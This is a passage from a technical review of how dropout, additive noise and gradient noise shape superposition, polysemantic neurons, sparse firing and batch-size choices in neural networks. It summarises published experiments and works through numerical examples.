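The toy model has very few hidden units for its features, so there is little room for copies. For networks with more room, Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout favours redundancy. They treat a layer as a communication channel with capacity *C*, the largest amount of information that it can pass on reliably. Dropout removes a fraction *D* of the units. If the code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction *D* of whatever information remains, so after *N* such layers the capacity is

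$$C(1-D)^N.$$

With enough redundancy, the network can repair the damage after each layer, and the capacity is $C(1-D)$ regardless of the number of layers. For *D* = 0.1 and *N* = 12 layers, a code without redundancy retains 28% of the capacity and a redundant code retains 90%.

The proof compares a dropped unit to an erased symbol in a message. However, a zero could mean either that dropout removed the unit or that its activation was zero. A code can avoid this ambiguity by never using zero, which reduces the unit's capacity very little if activations are precise. For example, excluding zero from a unit with 256 distinguishable values reduces its capacity from 8 bits to 7.994.

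Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to trained networks. The proof covers a single dropout layer whose units are independent, have the same capacity and are dropped independently. The result extends to many layers only if each layer can reconstruct the lost information before the next layer while also carrying out its own part of the task. Units in a ReLU network are also often exactly zero, which the code in the proof avoids. More fundamentally, the theorem concerns the best possible code, which gradient descent may not find. Capacity is also not always scarce. A classifier with ten classes needs at most 3.3 bits to give its answer, far less than a layer of precise activations can hold.

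The coding argument also explains why redundancy might produce polysemantic neurons instead of exact copies. Suppose four linear units have to store two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying gives the activations $(x_1, x_1, x_2, x_2)$. An alternative is

$$(x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1+x_2,\; x_1-x_2).$$

In the mixed version, any two of the four units are enough to work out both features. Two of the units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to both features. At a dropout rate of *p* = 0.1, the copied version loses a feature when both of its copies are dropped, which happens for at least one feature in 2.0% of draws. The mixed version loses information only when at least three units are dropped, which happens in 0.4% of draws. This advantage requires later layers to detect which units are missing and adjust, which a fixed linear readout cannot do.

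Marshall and Kirchner tested whether training can find an error-correcting code by training a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout. They estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. After training, this information no longer decayed exponentially with depth. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a code, but it doesn't show that these codes are common, because this network was built so that preserving any information required error correction.

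They also looked for redundancy in an image autoencoder based on ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 at dropout rates of up to 80%. For each layer, they measured how the variance of the activations was divided among independent directions. In a highly redundant layer, a few directions hold most of the variance because many units vary together. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions. In the middle and late layers, the variance also fell in a step-like pattern, as expected of an error-correcting code. This agrees with the theoretical result in the previous section that dropout in networks with one hidden layer favours maps with few independent directions.

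The same pattern could arise if the network encoded less about its input. Marshall and Kirchner found that random projections of the activations explained more of the variation in the input at higher dropout rates, which is evidence against this explanation. However, a random projection mostly picks up coarse information that is present in many units, so finer details could disappear without much effect on this measure. The experiment therefore does not distinguish added redundancy from lost features.

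### Fewer effective features in a parity task

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured the number of features more directly in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained small networks on three parity tasks, each with its own four bits. The input contains all 12 bits and three entries that indicate which task is active. The network has to report whether that task's four bits contain an odd number of ones. If task 2 is active and its bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is yes, whatever the other eight bits are. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

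To count features, Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on the hidden activations, with a dictionary four times as large as the layer. They added up how strongly each dictionary entry was active over all the inputs, and divided by the total for all entries to get its share $q_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

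Four entries with equal shares of the activity give *F* = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6. Entries that are rarely or weakly active therefore count for less. The measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of units, and a value above 1 means the layer encodes more effective features than it has units.

As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The reduction was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves less room for others, so the network loses the less essential ones. A layer of 16 units could hold 16 features with one unit each, but only four features with four separate units each. A layer of 128 units could still hold 32 features with four units each. The parity tasks may require fewer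 than that, which would explain why the reduction was smaller in wide networks.

Accuracy fell along with the number of features, though, which makes the result harder to interpret. At a dropout rate of 0.9, an average of only 1.6 of 16 hidden units remain active in a training step. A network trained this way may have fewer features because it failed to learn the tasks, not because it encoded them redundantly. Unlike the toy-model experiments, this one did not compare networks with equal accuracy.

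The measure also does not count how many units carry each feature, because an SAE can represent five identical copies with a single dictionary entry. The experiment therefore did not measure redundancy, which is a proposed explanation for the decrease. Testing that explanation would require something like ablating units and checking how much of each feature remains. Bereska and colleagues caution that the measure depends on how the SAE is trained, so it is better for comparing networks than for giving literal feature counts.

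Even such comparisons can go wrong if dropout changes the size of the activations. The SAE's sparsity penalty grows in proportion to the size of the activations, while its reconstruction error grows with the square, so the same penalty setting suppresses more features in a network with smaller activations. This could have contributed to the decrease or partly hidden it, depending on whether dropout made the activations smaller or larger. They describe their findings on dropout as preliminary.

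### More polysemantic neurons with less superposition

Marshall and Kirchner's argument predicts that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, while the toy models and the parity networks suggest that it reduces superposition. Both claims can be true, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features have a neuron each, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions remain perpendicular, and there are two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. They also review work on how polysemantic neurons can form by accident, even in layers with more than enough neurons for the features. Several features happen to start out on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise keeps them there.

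The codes in this section combine the two properties in different ways:

| Code | Features and units | Polysemantic units | After losing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per feature | 2 features, 2 units | None | One feature is lost |
| Copies | 2 features, 4 units | None | Both features survive |
| Sums and differences | 2 features, 4 units | 2 of 4 | Both features survive |
| Pentagon | 5 features, 2 units | Both | Some features look like others |

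If dropout moved a network from the pentagon towards one of the redundant codes, the number of features per unit would fall. Whether the neurons also became more polysemantic would depend on the starting point and the kind of redundancy. Moving from one unit per feature to sums and differences makes them more polysemantic without creating superposition, while moving from the pentagon to copies makes them less polysemantic.

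The two claims are therefore compatible, but none of these experiments demonstrated both in the same network. In the two-unit toy model, dropout replaced a pentagon with antipodal pairs along the axes, so each neuron went from carrying five features to two, and polysemanticity and superposition fell together. Marshall and Kirchner's image networks showed signs of redundancy, but the measurements covered whole layers, where redundancy can come from copies as well as mixtures. The parity-network experiments measured the total number of effective features, not what each neuron responds to. A proper test would train otherwise identical networks at several dropout rates and measure how many features the layer encodes, how many neurons carry each feature, and how many features each neuron carries.

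Whether redundant neurons are copies or mixtures matters more for interpretability than how much redundancy there is. Neurons that copy the same feature each still have a single meaning, although ablating one of them reveals little. If neurons instead mix several features, a description of a single neuron is incomplete even if the layer has more units than features, so reducing superposition would not be enough to make individual neurons interpretable.

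### What is known about large models

*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), which uses dropout to detect unusual inputs to specialised language models, cites Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument as background for the idea that these models learn polysemantic codes with built-in redundancy. But Marshall and Kirchner did not train language models at different dropout rates. They did analyse GPT-2 XL, and found that the variance of its activations was spread over many directions at every depth, which by their own criterion is a sign of relatively little redundancy.

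There is better evidence on whether the neuron axes are special in language models, though it does not isolate the effect of dropout. The question mainly concerns the residual stream, which has no privileged basis on the standard account. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They gave pairs of models the same 627 sentences and matched each unit in one model with the unit in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then measured the matched units' correlations on held-out sentences, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's activations.

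The rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Individual axes also aligned better with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, than randomly rotated axes did. But a rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original axes in every case, so most features do not line up with single units. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

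They also followed five sizes of the Pythia language models through training. The gap between the original and rotated axes was close to zero at the start, averaging 0.003, and grew to 0.014 by the end, mostly late in training. Something about training therefore makes the axes special. One possible cause is Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the update of each weight separately and so does not treat all directions alike. Some transformers also apply dropout where activations would otherwise have no preferred axes, such as after the attention layer, and the toy-model results suggest that this could contribute. But the 12 models differ in size, data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

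The toy results are also a poor guide to the size or direction of any effect in a large model. In the toy model, features aligned with the axes only at dropout rates of about 0.4 or more, whereas transformers typically used 0.1 if they used dropout at all. Low rates pushed sparse features away from the axes, the opposite of what de Varda and colleagues observed. None of the work described here trained large language models that differed only in their dropout rate and then compared their features. It is therefore unknown whether dropout makes the neurons of such models more polysemantic, reduces their superposition, or does both.

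## How additive noise makes neurons fire sparsely

Additive noise adds a random number to each value in a network, whereas dropout sets some values to zero. The numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and are redrawn at every training step. The noise can be added to the network's inputs, to the hidden units' summed inputs before the activation function, or to their activations afterwards. The location matters because a ReLU well below its threshold blocks only the noise added before it.

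### Noise on the activations

For a linear output and squared error, noise on the activations $a_i$ adds variance to the output. The table compares the formulas already given for dropout and fixed-size Gaussian noise with the one for a third type:

| Noise on each activation | Variance added to the output |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed size | $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$ |
| Gaussian, variance equal to the activation ("Poisson-like") | $\sum_i a_i w_i^2$ |
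| Dropout | $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i a_i^2 w_i^2$ |

Fixed Gaussian noise penalises large outgoing weights but does not push neurons to be inactive. Training can also shrink the penalty by scaling up the activations, since doubling every activation and halving the outgoing weights divides the penalty by four without changing the output.

Poole and colleagues point out that the penalty from Poisson-like noise drives many non-negative activations to zero. Reducing an activation from 0.1 to 0 lowers this penalty by $0.1w^2$ but lowers the dropout penalty (at *p* = 0.5) by only $0.01w^2$, so dropout has little effect on activations that are already small.

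They also compared the three types of noise in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units. On the MNIST test set, the network made 154 errors without noise, 110 with dropout, 92 with Poisson-like noise and 85 with fixed Gaussian noise. All three types made both layers sparser, meaning that each neuron responded to fewer images and each image activated fewer neurons. Dropout gave the sparsest first layer and fixed Gaussian noise the sparsest second layer.

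The table doesn't predict this result for fixed Gaussian noise. Two possible explanations both involve noise that arrives before an activation function. Noise on the first layer's activations may cause the sparsity because it reaches the second layer before its ReLU. Or the sparsity may come from the noise that Poole and colleagues also added to the inputs in these runs, rather than from the hidden-layer noise.

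Poole and colleagues also found that all three types of noise spread the activations' variance over more directions. Marshall and Kirchner found the opposite for dropout in their image autoencoder. The two networks had different tasks and architectures, so neither result is safe to generalise.

### The Jacobian penalty

The standard analysis of input noise assumes that the noise is small. The Jacobian $J$ of a network lists how fast each output changes as each input changes. For a small disturbance ε, the output is then approximately $f(x) + J\varepsilon$. The disturbance averages to zero, so the expected squared error for a target *t* is

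$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t-f(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 \approx \|t-f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Training with small Gaussian noise on the inputs therefore penalises sensitivity to the inputs.

In the two-unit network from the first section, both units are active for the input (1, 2), so the output is $5x_1$, the Jacobian is (5, 0) and the penalty is 25σ². For the input (1, 5), unit 2 has a total of −0.5 and is off, so the output is $x_1+x_2$, the Jacobian is (1, 1) and the penalty is 2σ². An inactive unit adds nothing to the Jacobian, so the penalty seems to favour sparse firing.

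*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained with the Jacobian penalty in place of noise did not become sparse, although its appendix argues that the penalty should push units off. The networks probably stayed dense because a ReLU's slope is 1 whether its total input is 0.01 or 5. Slightly lowering an active unit's bias therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty only by changing the weights, not by lowering the bias to switch the unit off.

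(Bricken and colleagues also corrected the small-noise formula for input noise in Poole and colleagues' paper, which multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. Poole and colleagues confirmed the problem. It does not affect the exact formula for noise on the activations.)

### What happens near the threshold

Noise of realistic size can push a neuron across its threshold, an effect the Jacobian does not capture. Bricken and colleagues studied this effect in an autoencoder with one hidden ReLU layer. The autoencoder receives an image with Gaussian noise added to every input and has to reconstruct the clean image.

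Suppose a neuron's total without noise is $z$, and its incoming weights have length $\|w\|$. The noise on its total is then Gaussian with standard deviation $s=\sigma\|w\|$. On average, the noise raises the neuron's activation by

$$s\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{z}{s}\right)-|z|\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{|z|}{s}\right),$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The average rises because the ReLU passes on upward disturbances in full but cuts off downward ones at zero. For $s=1$, the formula and the corresponding one for the squared disturbance give:

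| Total without noise | Average rise in activation | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

Bricken and colleagues derive three pressures that additive noise puts on neurons. The first is to stay off, because the squared disturbance to a neuron's output falls steadily as its total input falls, and a neuron far below its threshold passes on almost no noise. Some neurons must still be active to reconstruct the input, so the network has to trade accuracy against noise.

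The second pressure is to fire with a wide margin. The average rise is largest at the threshold, so a neuron that has to fire should end up well above it. Weights that match a distinctive pattern help, combined with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off when the pattern is absent. Larger weights do not help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. The argument for this pressure is weaker than for the first, because the loss multiplies the average rise by the current reconstruction error, so the rise can cancel an error as well as add to one.

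Third, input noise pushes neurons to specialise. Neurons with similar incoming weights receive similar noise, so their errors add up. For example, if two active neurons far above the threshold each receive noise of variance 1 and contribute to an output with a weight of 0.5, the output's noise variance is 0.5 when their inputs are separate. It rises to 1 when they share the same inputs and incoming weights, which is the same as for a single neuron with an output weight of 1. Copying a neuron therefore doesn't reduce the effect of input noise, but it does reduce the effect of dropout, which acts on each copy independently.

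### Sparse networks on CIFAR-10

The main experiments trained autoencoders with 10,000 hidden neurons on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Some autoencoders received the raw pixels, which are 3,072 numbers per image. Others received a 256-number summary of each image from a network already trained to classify photographs. Most of the sparsity measurements come from the autoencoders that received summaries, and the images of what neurons detect come from those that received pixels.

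As the noise increased, the share of neurons active for an average image fell. Almost all biases settled at the same negative value and the incoming weights at the same length, so every image activated roughly the same number of neurons. When Bricken and colleagues forced all neurons to share a single bias, performance and sparsity hardly changed. The sparsity also did not come from dead neurons, which never fire for any image and so leave a smaller but dense network. (Such neurons did appear when training with the Adam optimiser continued long after the network had become sparse.)

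When the inputs were pixels, many neurons developed recognisable receptive fields (the pattern of pixels a neuron responds to most strongly). Some neurons responded to edges at a particular angle, and others to a small spot with a contrasting surround. Both types occur in animal visual systems. The receptive fields were clearest at intermediate noise levels (σ between 0.3 and 1.5). An explicit L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the activations, produced edge detectors but no spot detectors.

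The networks stayed sparse after the noise was removed. Bricken and colleagues trained with noise for 800 passes through the data, then reduced it to zero over another 800. Reconstruction was as good as in networks trained without noise. In a classification version of the experiment, 66% of neurons were active in the network trained without noise, compared with 55% after training at σ = 0.1 and 45% at σ = 0.3. Validation accuracy was slightly higher after training with noise, at 94.3% compared with 93.4%. At higher noise levels, some neurons died as the noise was reduced, but too few to account for all the sparsity.

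On the image summaries, however, SGD with a low learning rate or large batches found a solution in which about half the neurons stayed active, with the same training loss as the sparse one. Bricken and colleagues suggest that large batches remove the effect of the input noise by averaging it out, but in their own derivation the three pressures remain after averaging over the noise. A more consistent explanation is that the summaries allow both dense and sparse solutions, and that randomness in the updates helps SGD reach the sparse ones. On raw pixels, the network became sparse even with all 50,000 images in one batch.

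### Deeper networks and a small language model

The results in deeper networks were mixed. AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, lost about 20 percentage points of validation accuracy after training with noisy pixels, even though Bricken and colleagues had removed the noise by the end. Its sparsity came from dead neurons, but eliminating them did not restore the accuracy. In a three-layer network, injecting noise before the second or third layer led the earlier layers to produce very large activations, which made the fixed-size noise relatively small, as described above.

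A small language model coped much better. It had the GPT-2 design but only three blocks, and trained on WikiText-103 with noise before each MLP. The noise ended after 200,000 steps, and training then continued to 1.7 million:

| Noise (σ) | Active neurons in MLP 1, 2 and 3 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17%, 18%, 30% | 3.048 |
| 0.8 | 16%, 6%, 19% | 3.002 |
| 3 | 6%, 2%, 14% | 3.011 |
| 8 | 1%, 0.1%, 6% | 3.134 |

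Up to σ = 3, the noise made the model much sparser without increasing validation loss, and the sparsity lasted through about 1.5 million steps of further training. Only the share of active neurons was shown to be stable, since individual neurons could have changed what they responded to without affecting any of these numbers. The model is also tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

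Bricken and colleagues present better interpretability as a potential benefit, but they did not measure it. Their evidence that neurons specialise is mainly how the receptive fields look. When they tried to quantify specialisation, for instance by the cosine similarity between weight vectors, the random-looking weights of the network trained without noise scored better than the structured ones. They did show that the errors noise caused in different neurons were less correlated in networks trained with more noise. But sparse firing alone would reduce these correlations, because two neurons have correlated errors only if the noise affects both. None of these tests counted how many features a neuron responded to.

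### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Pressure towards sparse activity can also create polysemantic neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) identified the accidental kind mentioned in the previous section and showed that regularisation and noise in the hidden layer can each cause it.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier account of the work, explains the mechanism with an autoencoder like Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features and an L1 penalty on the activations. At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Learning increases these weights in proportion to their size, while the L1 penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature has weight on only one neuron.

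The winner is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start. With *m* neurons, two features have the same initial winner with probability 1/*m*. In half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs. The features then form an antipodal pair, which the final ReLU can separate as long as only one of them is present, so training has no reason to move either feature. Among *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

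$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, and still about four out of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

Noise can replace the L1 penalty only if it makes representing a feature on one neuron better than spreading it over several. In this model the hidden layer has no activation function, so Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron has no such preference. Other distributions do. Suppose a feature is absent and its read-out lies 1 below the threshold of the final ReLU. The noise on each neuron has variance 1, and the feature's direction is either (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71). The expected squared false signal is then:

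| Noise on each neuron | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over two |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Gaussian | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| +2 or −2 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 | 0.125 | 0.084 |

When a feature is spread across several neurons, their independent noise adds up to a total that is more like a Gaussian. This is a disadvantage if each neuron's noise has fewer extreme values than a Gaussian, so noise of limited size, such as ±1, favours using a single neuron. It is an advantage if the noise has more extreme values, so rare large shocks favour spreading. The preference reverses if the read-out for an absent feature is above the threshold, but training discourages such false signals. In Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder, Gaussian noise could favour single neurons because the hidden layer had its own ReLU.

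Sharing causes unusually little interference in the toy model because each training input contains only one feature. If both features of an antipodal pair are present, they partly cancel, as in the first section. A hidden layer with a ReLU also cannot store such a pair on one neuron, because it has no negative activations. In their 2026 review of superposition, Shi and colleagues conclude that the work establishes the mechanism in stylised settings, and note that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models.

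### Sparse firing is not the same as one feature per neuron

A neuron can be sparse, meaning it rarely fires, and still be polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated features. For example, a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each present in 1% of images, fires for only about 2% of images. Conversely, a neuron that detects only daylight has a single meaning, even though it might fire for half of all images.

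Rare features can even make it more useful for features to share neurons, as in the toy model from the first section. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analysed how a toy model can best divide its limited dimensions among features. Polysemantic neurons were more common when the inputs were sparser. This result concerns sparse inputs rather than sparse firing, but neurons that represent rare features also tend to fire rarely.

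Some evidence supports the hope that noise would give neurons single meanings. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Networks with the same loss differed greatly in how many neurons responded to only one feature. The single-feature neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Starting all the biases near −1 reliably led to networks with mostly single-feature neurons. In these networks, the negative biases probably filter out interference from other features. Noisy training also produces negative biases, so it might have a similar effect, but Jermyn and colleagues used no noise.

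*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that classifiers built on monosemantic features handled noisy inputs and wrong labels better than classifiers built on polysemantic ones, with a 13.7% gain in accuracy at 90% label noise. This suggests that monosemantic features are useful once a network has them, but it doesn't show whether noise during training creates them.

Jermyn and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Lecomte and colleagues. A push towards sparse activity accompanied single-feature neurons in the first model but helped create polysemantic neurons in the second. A plausible reason is how often features occur together. An average input in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments contained eight features, so two features on the same neuron would sometimes have been present together and caused errors. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, two such features were never present together,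 so an accidental overlap caused no errors.

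## Where gradient noise comes from and how large it is

Dropout and additive noise are optional, but gradient noise arises in every training run that computes its updates from random batches. For weights θ, the batch gradient is

$$g_B(\theta) = G(\theta) + \varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\Sigma(\theta)}{B},$$

where $G$ is the gradient over all the data, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. In the first section, two training examples gave gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight, so the variance is 4 for batches of one. If a batch instead contains two independent draws, its gradient is 3, 1, 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the variance halves to 2.

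The formula assumes independent draws. If no example can occur twice in a batch, the variance instead scales like $1/B - 1/D$ for a dataset of $D$ examples, as McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) note in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. In that case, a batch containing the whole dataset has no noise. In language-model pretraining, a batch is such a small part of the data that the correction hardly matters.

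### A weight that keeps fluctuating

Suppose a model has one weight θ and the loss on an example is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, where $x$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The best weight is 0, but every single example pulls the weight towards +1 or −1. The gradient for a batch is θ minus the batch average $\bar x$, so a step with learning rate η gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\,\bar x_t.$$

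The batch average has variance $1/B$ and is independent of the current weight. Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance $V$ must be the same before and after a step, so $V=(1-\eta)^2V+\eta^2/B$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V=\frac{\eta}{B(2-\eta)}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the variance is 0.0132 for $B=4$ and 0.0033 for $B=16$. The weight is typically about 0.11 away from the optimum in the first case and 0.06 in the second. More training at the same settings does not bring it closer.

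### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

When the learning rate is small, $V$ is close to $\eta/(2B)$, so the ratio $\eta/B$ determines how strongly the weight fluctuates. Each step adds variance $\eta^2/B$, and the weight takes about $1/\eta$ steps to forget an earlier disturbance, so roughly $\eta/B$ accumulates. The ratio is a less reliable guide when steps are large. In all four rows below it is 0.025, which predicts a variance of 0.0125:

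| Learning rate | Batch size | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1 | 0.0127 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 0.0156 |
| 1.6 | 64 | 0.0625 |

The ratio also has to change for Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, quadrupling the batch halves that size, so Adam's effective step doubles. Keeping the noise strength constant then requires the learning rate to grow with the square root of the batch size, not in proportion to it. Measured exponents are close to this prediction of 0.5. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports 0.56 for the best learning rate. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) settled on 0.53 by trial in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which describes the training software for the Olmo language models.

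Many theoretical papers replace SGD with a continuous random process:

$$d\theta = -G(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is the random movement of a Brownian motion. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), who use this equation in *Stochastic Collapse*, point out that it matches the mean and covariance of SGD but is not what SGD turns into as the steps become infinitely small. In that limit the noise term disappears too, because it contains η.

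For the single weight, the continuous process predicts a variance of $\eta/(2B)$ at any learning rate, but real SGD stops settling once $\eta$ reaches 2. The predicted distribution can also be wrong. With $\eta = 0.5$ and batches of one, SGD spreads the weight evenly between −1 and 1, while the continuous process gives a bell curve with about 5% of its probability outside that range.

### Noise with a direction

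In the example above, the noise is the same whatever the weight is, but in a network it depends on the current weights. In the two-unit network from the first section, for example, the two training examples give gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, −2) for the output weights, with an average of (1, −0.5). The noise in a batch of one is either (2, 1.5) or (−2, −1.5), so it always lies along the same line.

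If the output weights change from (1, 2) to (0.4, 2.8), the network fits both examples exactly. Both errors are then zero, so both gradients are zero and there is no gradient noise at any batch size. The single-weight model has no such point because no value of θ fits both +1 and −1.

Unlike gradient noise, added Gaussian noise of fixed size would disturb all the weights equally and keep moving the network away from a perfect fit. At the first step, it would also separate two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient noise cannot do that, because both units receive the same gradient from every batch.

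The noise is often strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. In the two-unit example, the noise lies along a line about 5 degrees from the direction of greatest curvature. With squared error, this happens because an example that produces large activations contributes both large gradients and high curvature. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that the covariance of the noise approximates the matrix of second derivatives of the loss near a minimum. This alignment affects which solutions SGD tends to find, including flat ones.

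### The gradient noise scale

Whether a given amount of noise is large depends on the size of the gradient itself. McCandlish and colleagues asked how much the loss can fall in a single step. Approximating the loss by its slope and curvature, they found that the best possible step on a batch of size $B$ lowers the expected loss by

$$\Delta L(B)=\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B},\qquad B_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}.$$

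Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from a noiseless gradient. $B_{\text{noise}}$, the gradient noise scale, is the batch size that achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch one tenth that size achieves 9%, and a batch ten times that size achieves 91%. Doubling a small batch therefore nearly doubles the progress per step, while doubling a very large one mostly wastes computation.

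Because computing $H$ takes a lot of computation, researchers usually assume that the loss curves equally in all directions, which gives the simplified noise scale $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\|G\|^2$. This simplification is exact for the single weight, since there is only one direction. The scale is then $1/\theta^2$, which rises from 1 at θ = 1 to 100 at θ = 0.1 because the gradient is ten times smaller while the noise is the same. For the output weights of the two-unit network, the simplified scale is 5 and the full one is 13, because the loss curves more sharply in the direction of the noise than in the direction of the average gradient.

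McCandlish and colleagues compared the simplified noise scale with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches become inefficient. By their definition, training at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Across tasks ranging from digit recognition to video games, they reported that the two quantities agreed to within about an order of magnitude. For a small language model, the average noise scale was 150,000 tokens and the critical size was 100,000. For an image autoencoder, the values were 2 and 40, which differ by more than an order of magnitude. The noise scale usually grew during training, as expected when the gradient shrinks faster than the noise.

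### Useful batch sizes in language-model training

Direct measurements on larger language models agree less well with the noise scale. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss for every smaller one. This size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simplified noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

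Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *OpenGNS*, a dataset of 433 training runs. The noise scale was too low for language models and image generators but too high for image classifiers. The two groups disagree partly because they used different definitions. Aach and colleagues counted a batch as too large once it needed 20% more computation to reach the same loss, while Merrill and colleagues only required the loss to recover within a fixed number of tokens, which allows larger batches. Both groups found that model size mattered little. In *OpenGNS*, models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss, although each setting was run with only one seed.

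Engineers use these results to raise the batch size during training. Merrill and colleagues doubled it twice while training a model with 1 billion parameters, and reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps than the original run. Tao and colleagues raised it from about 1 million to 25 million tokens in a run on 2 trillion tokens. They treat the simplified noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate of the critical batch size.

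Estimates differ on how fast the best batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, grows with the amount of data. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula to a large set of training runs and found that the best batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.57, so ten times the data would call for a batch about 3.7 times as large. Earlier estimates of the exponent range from 0.38 to 0.69.

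Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), however, trained language models stably with batches of a single sequence in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They made Adam's running average of squared gradients cover the same number of tokens at every batch size. In a model with 30 million parameters, all four optimisers they tested then did best with the smallest batches. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which small batches had done badly, and found that incomplete tuning had caused the poor results. Some of the apparent advantage of larger batches may therefore come from Adam settings that suit them.

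The learning rate can distort comparisons of batch sizes in a similar way. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that small batches needed less data to reach a high target loss, but large batches needed less to reach a low one. This contradicts the trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues proposed, in which larger batches always need at least as much data. But Zhou and colleagues used one constant learning rate for all batch sizes, so their small batches also had a higher $\eta/B$. In the one-weight example at η = 0.1, fluctuations keep the average loss 0.0066 above its minimum for $B=4$ and 0.0016 above it for $B=16$. The average loss for $B=4$ therefore can't reach a target 0.003 above the minimum, however much data is used, unless the learning rate is lowered.

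These comparisons of batch sizes use loss or benchmark scores. Runs with equal loss can still differ considerably in gradient noise, and the comparisons don't establish that such runs learn the same features.

### Adding gradient noise on purpose

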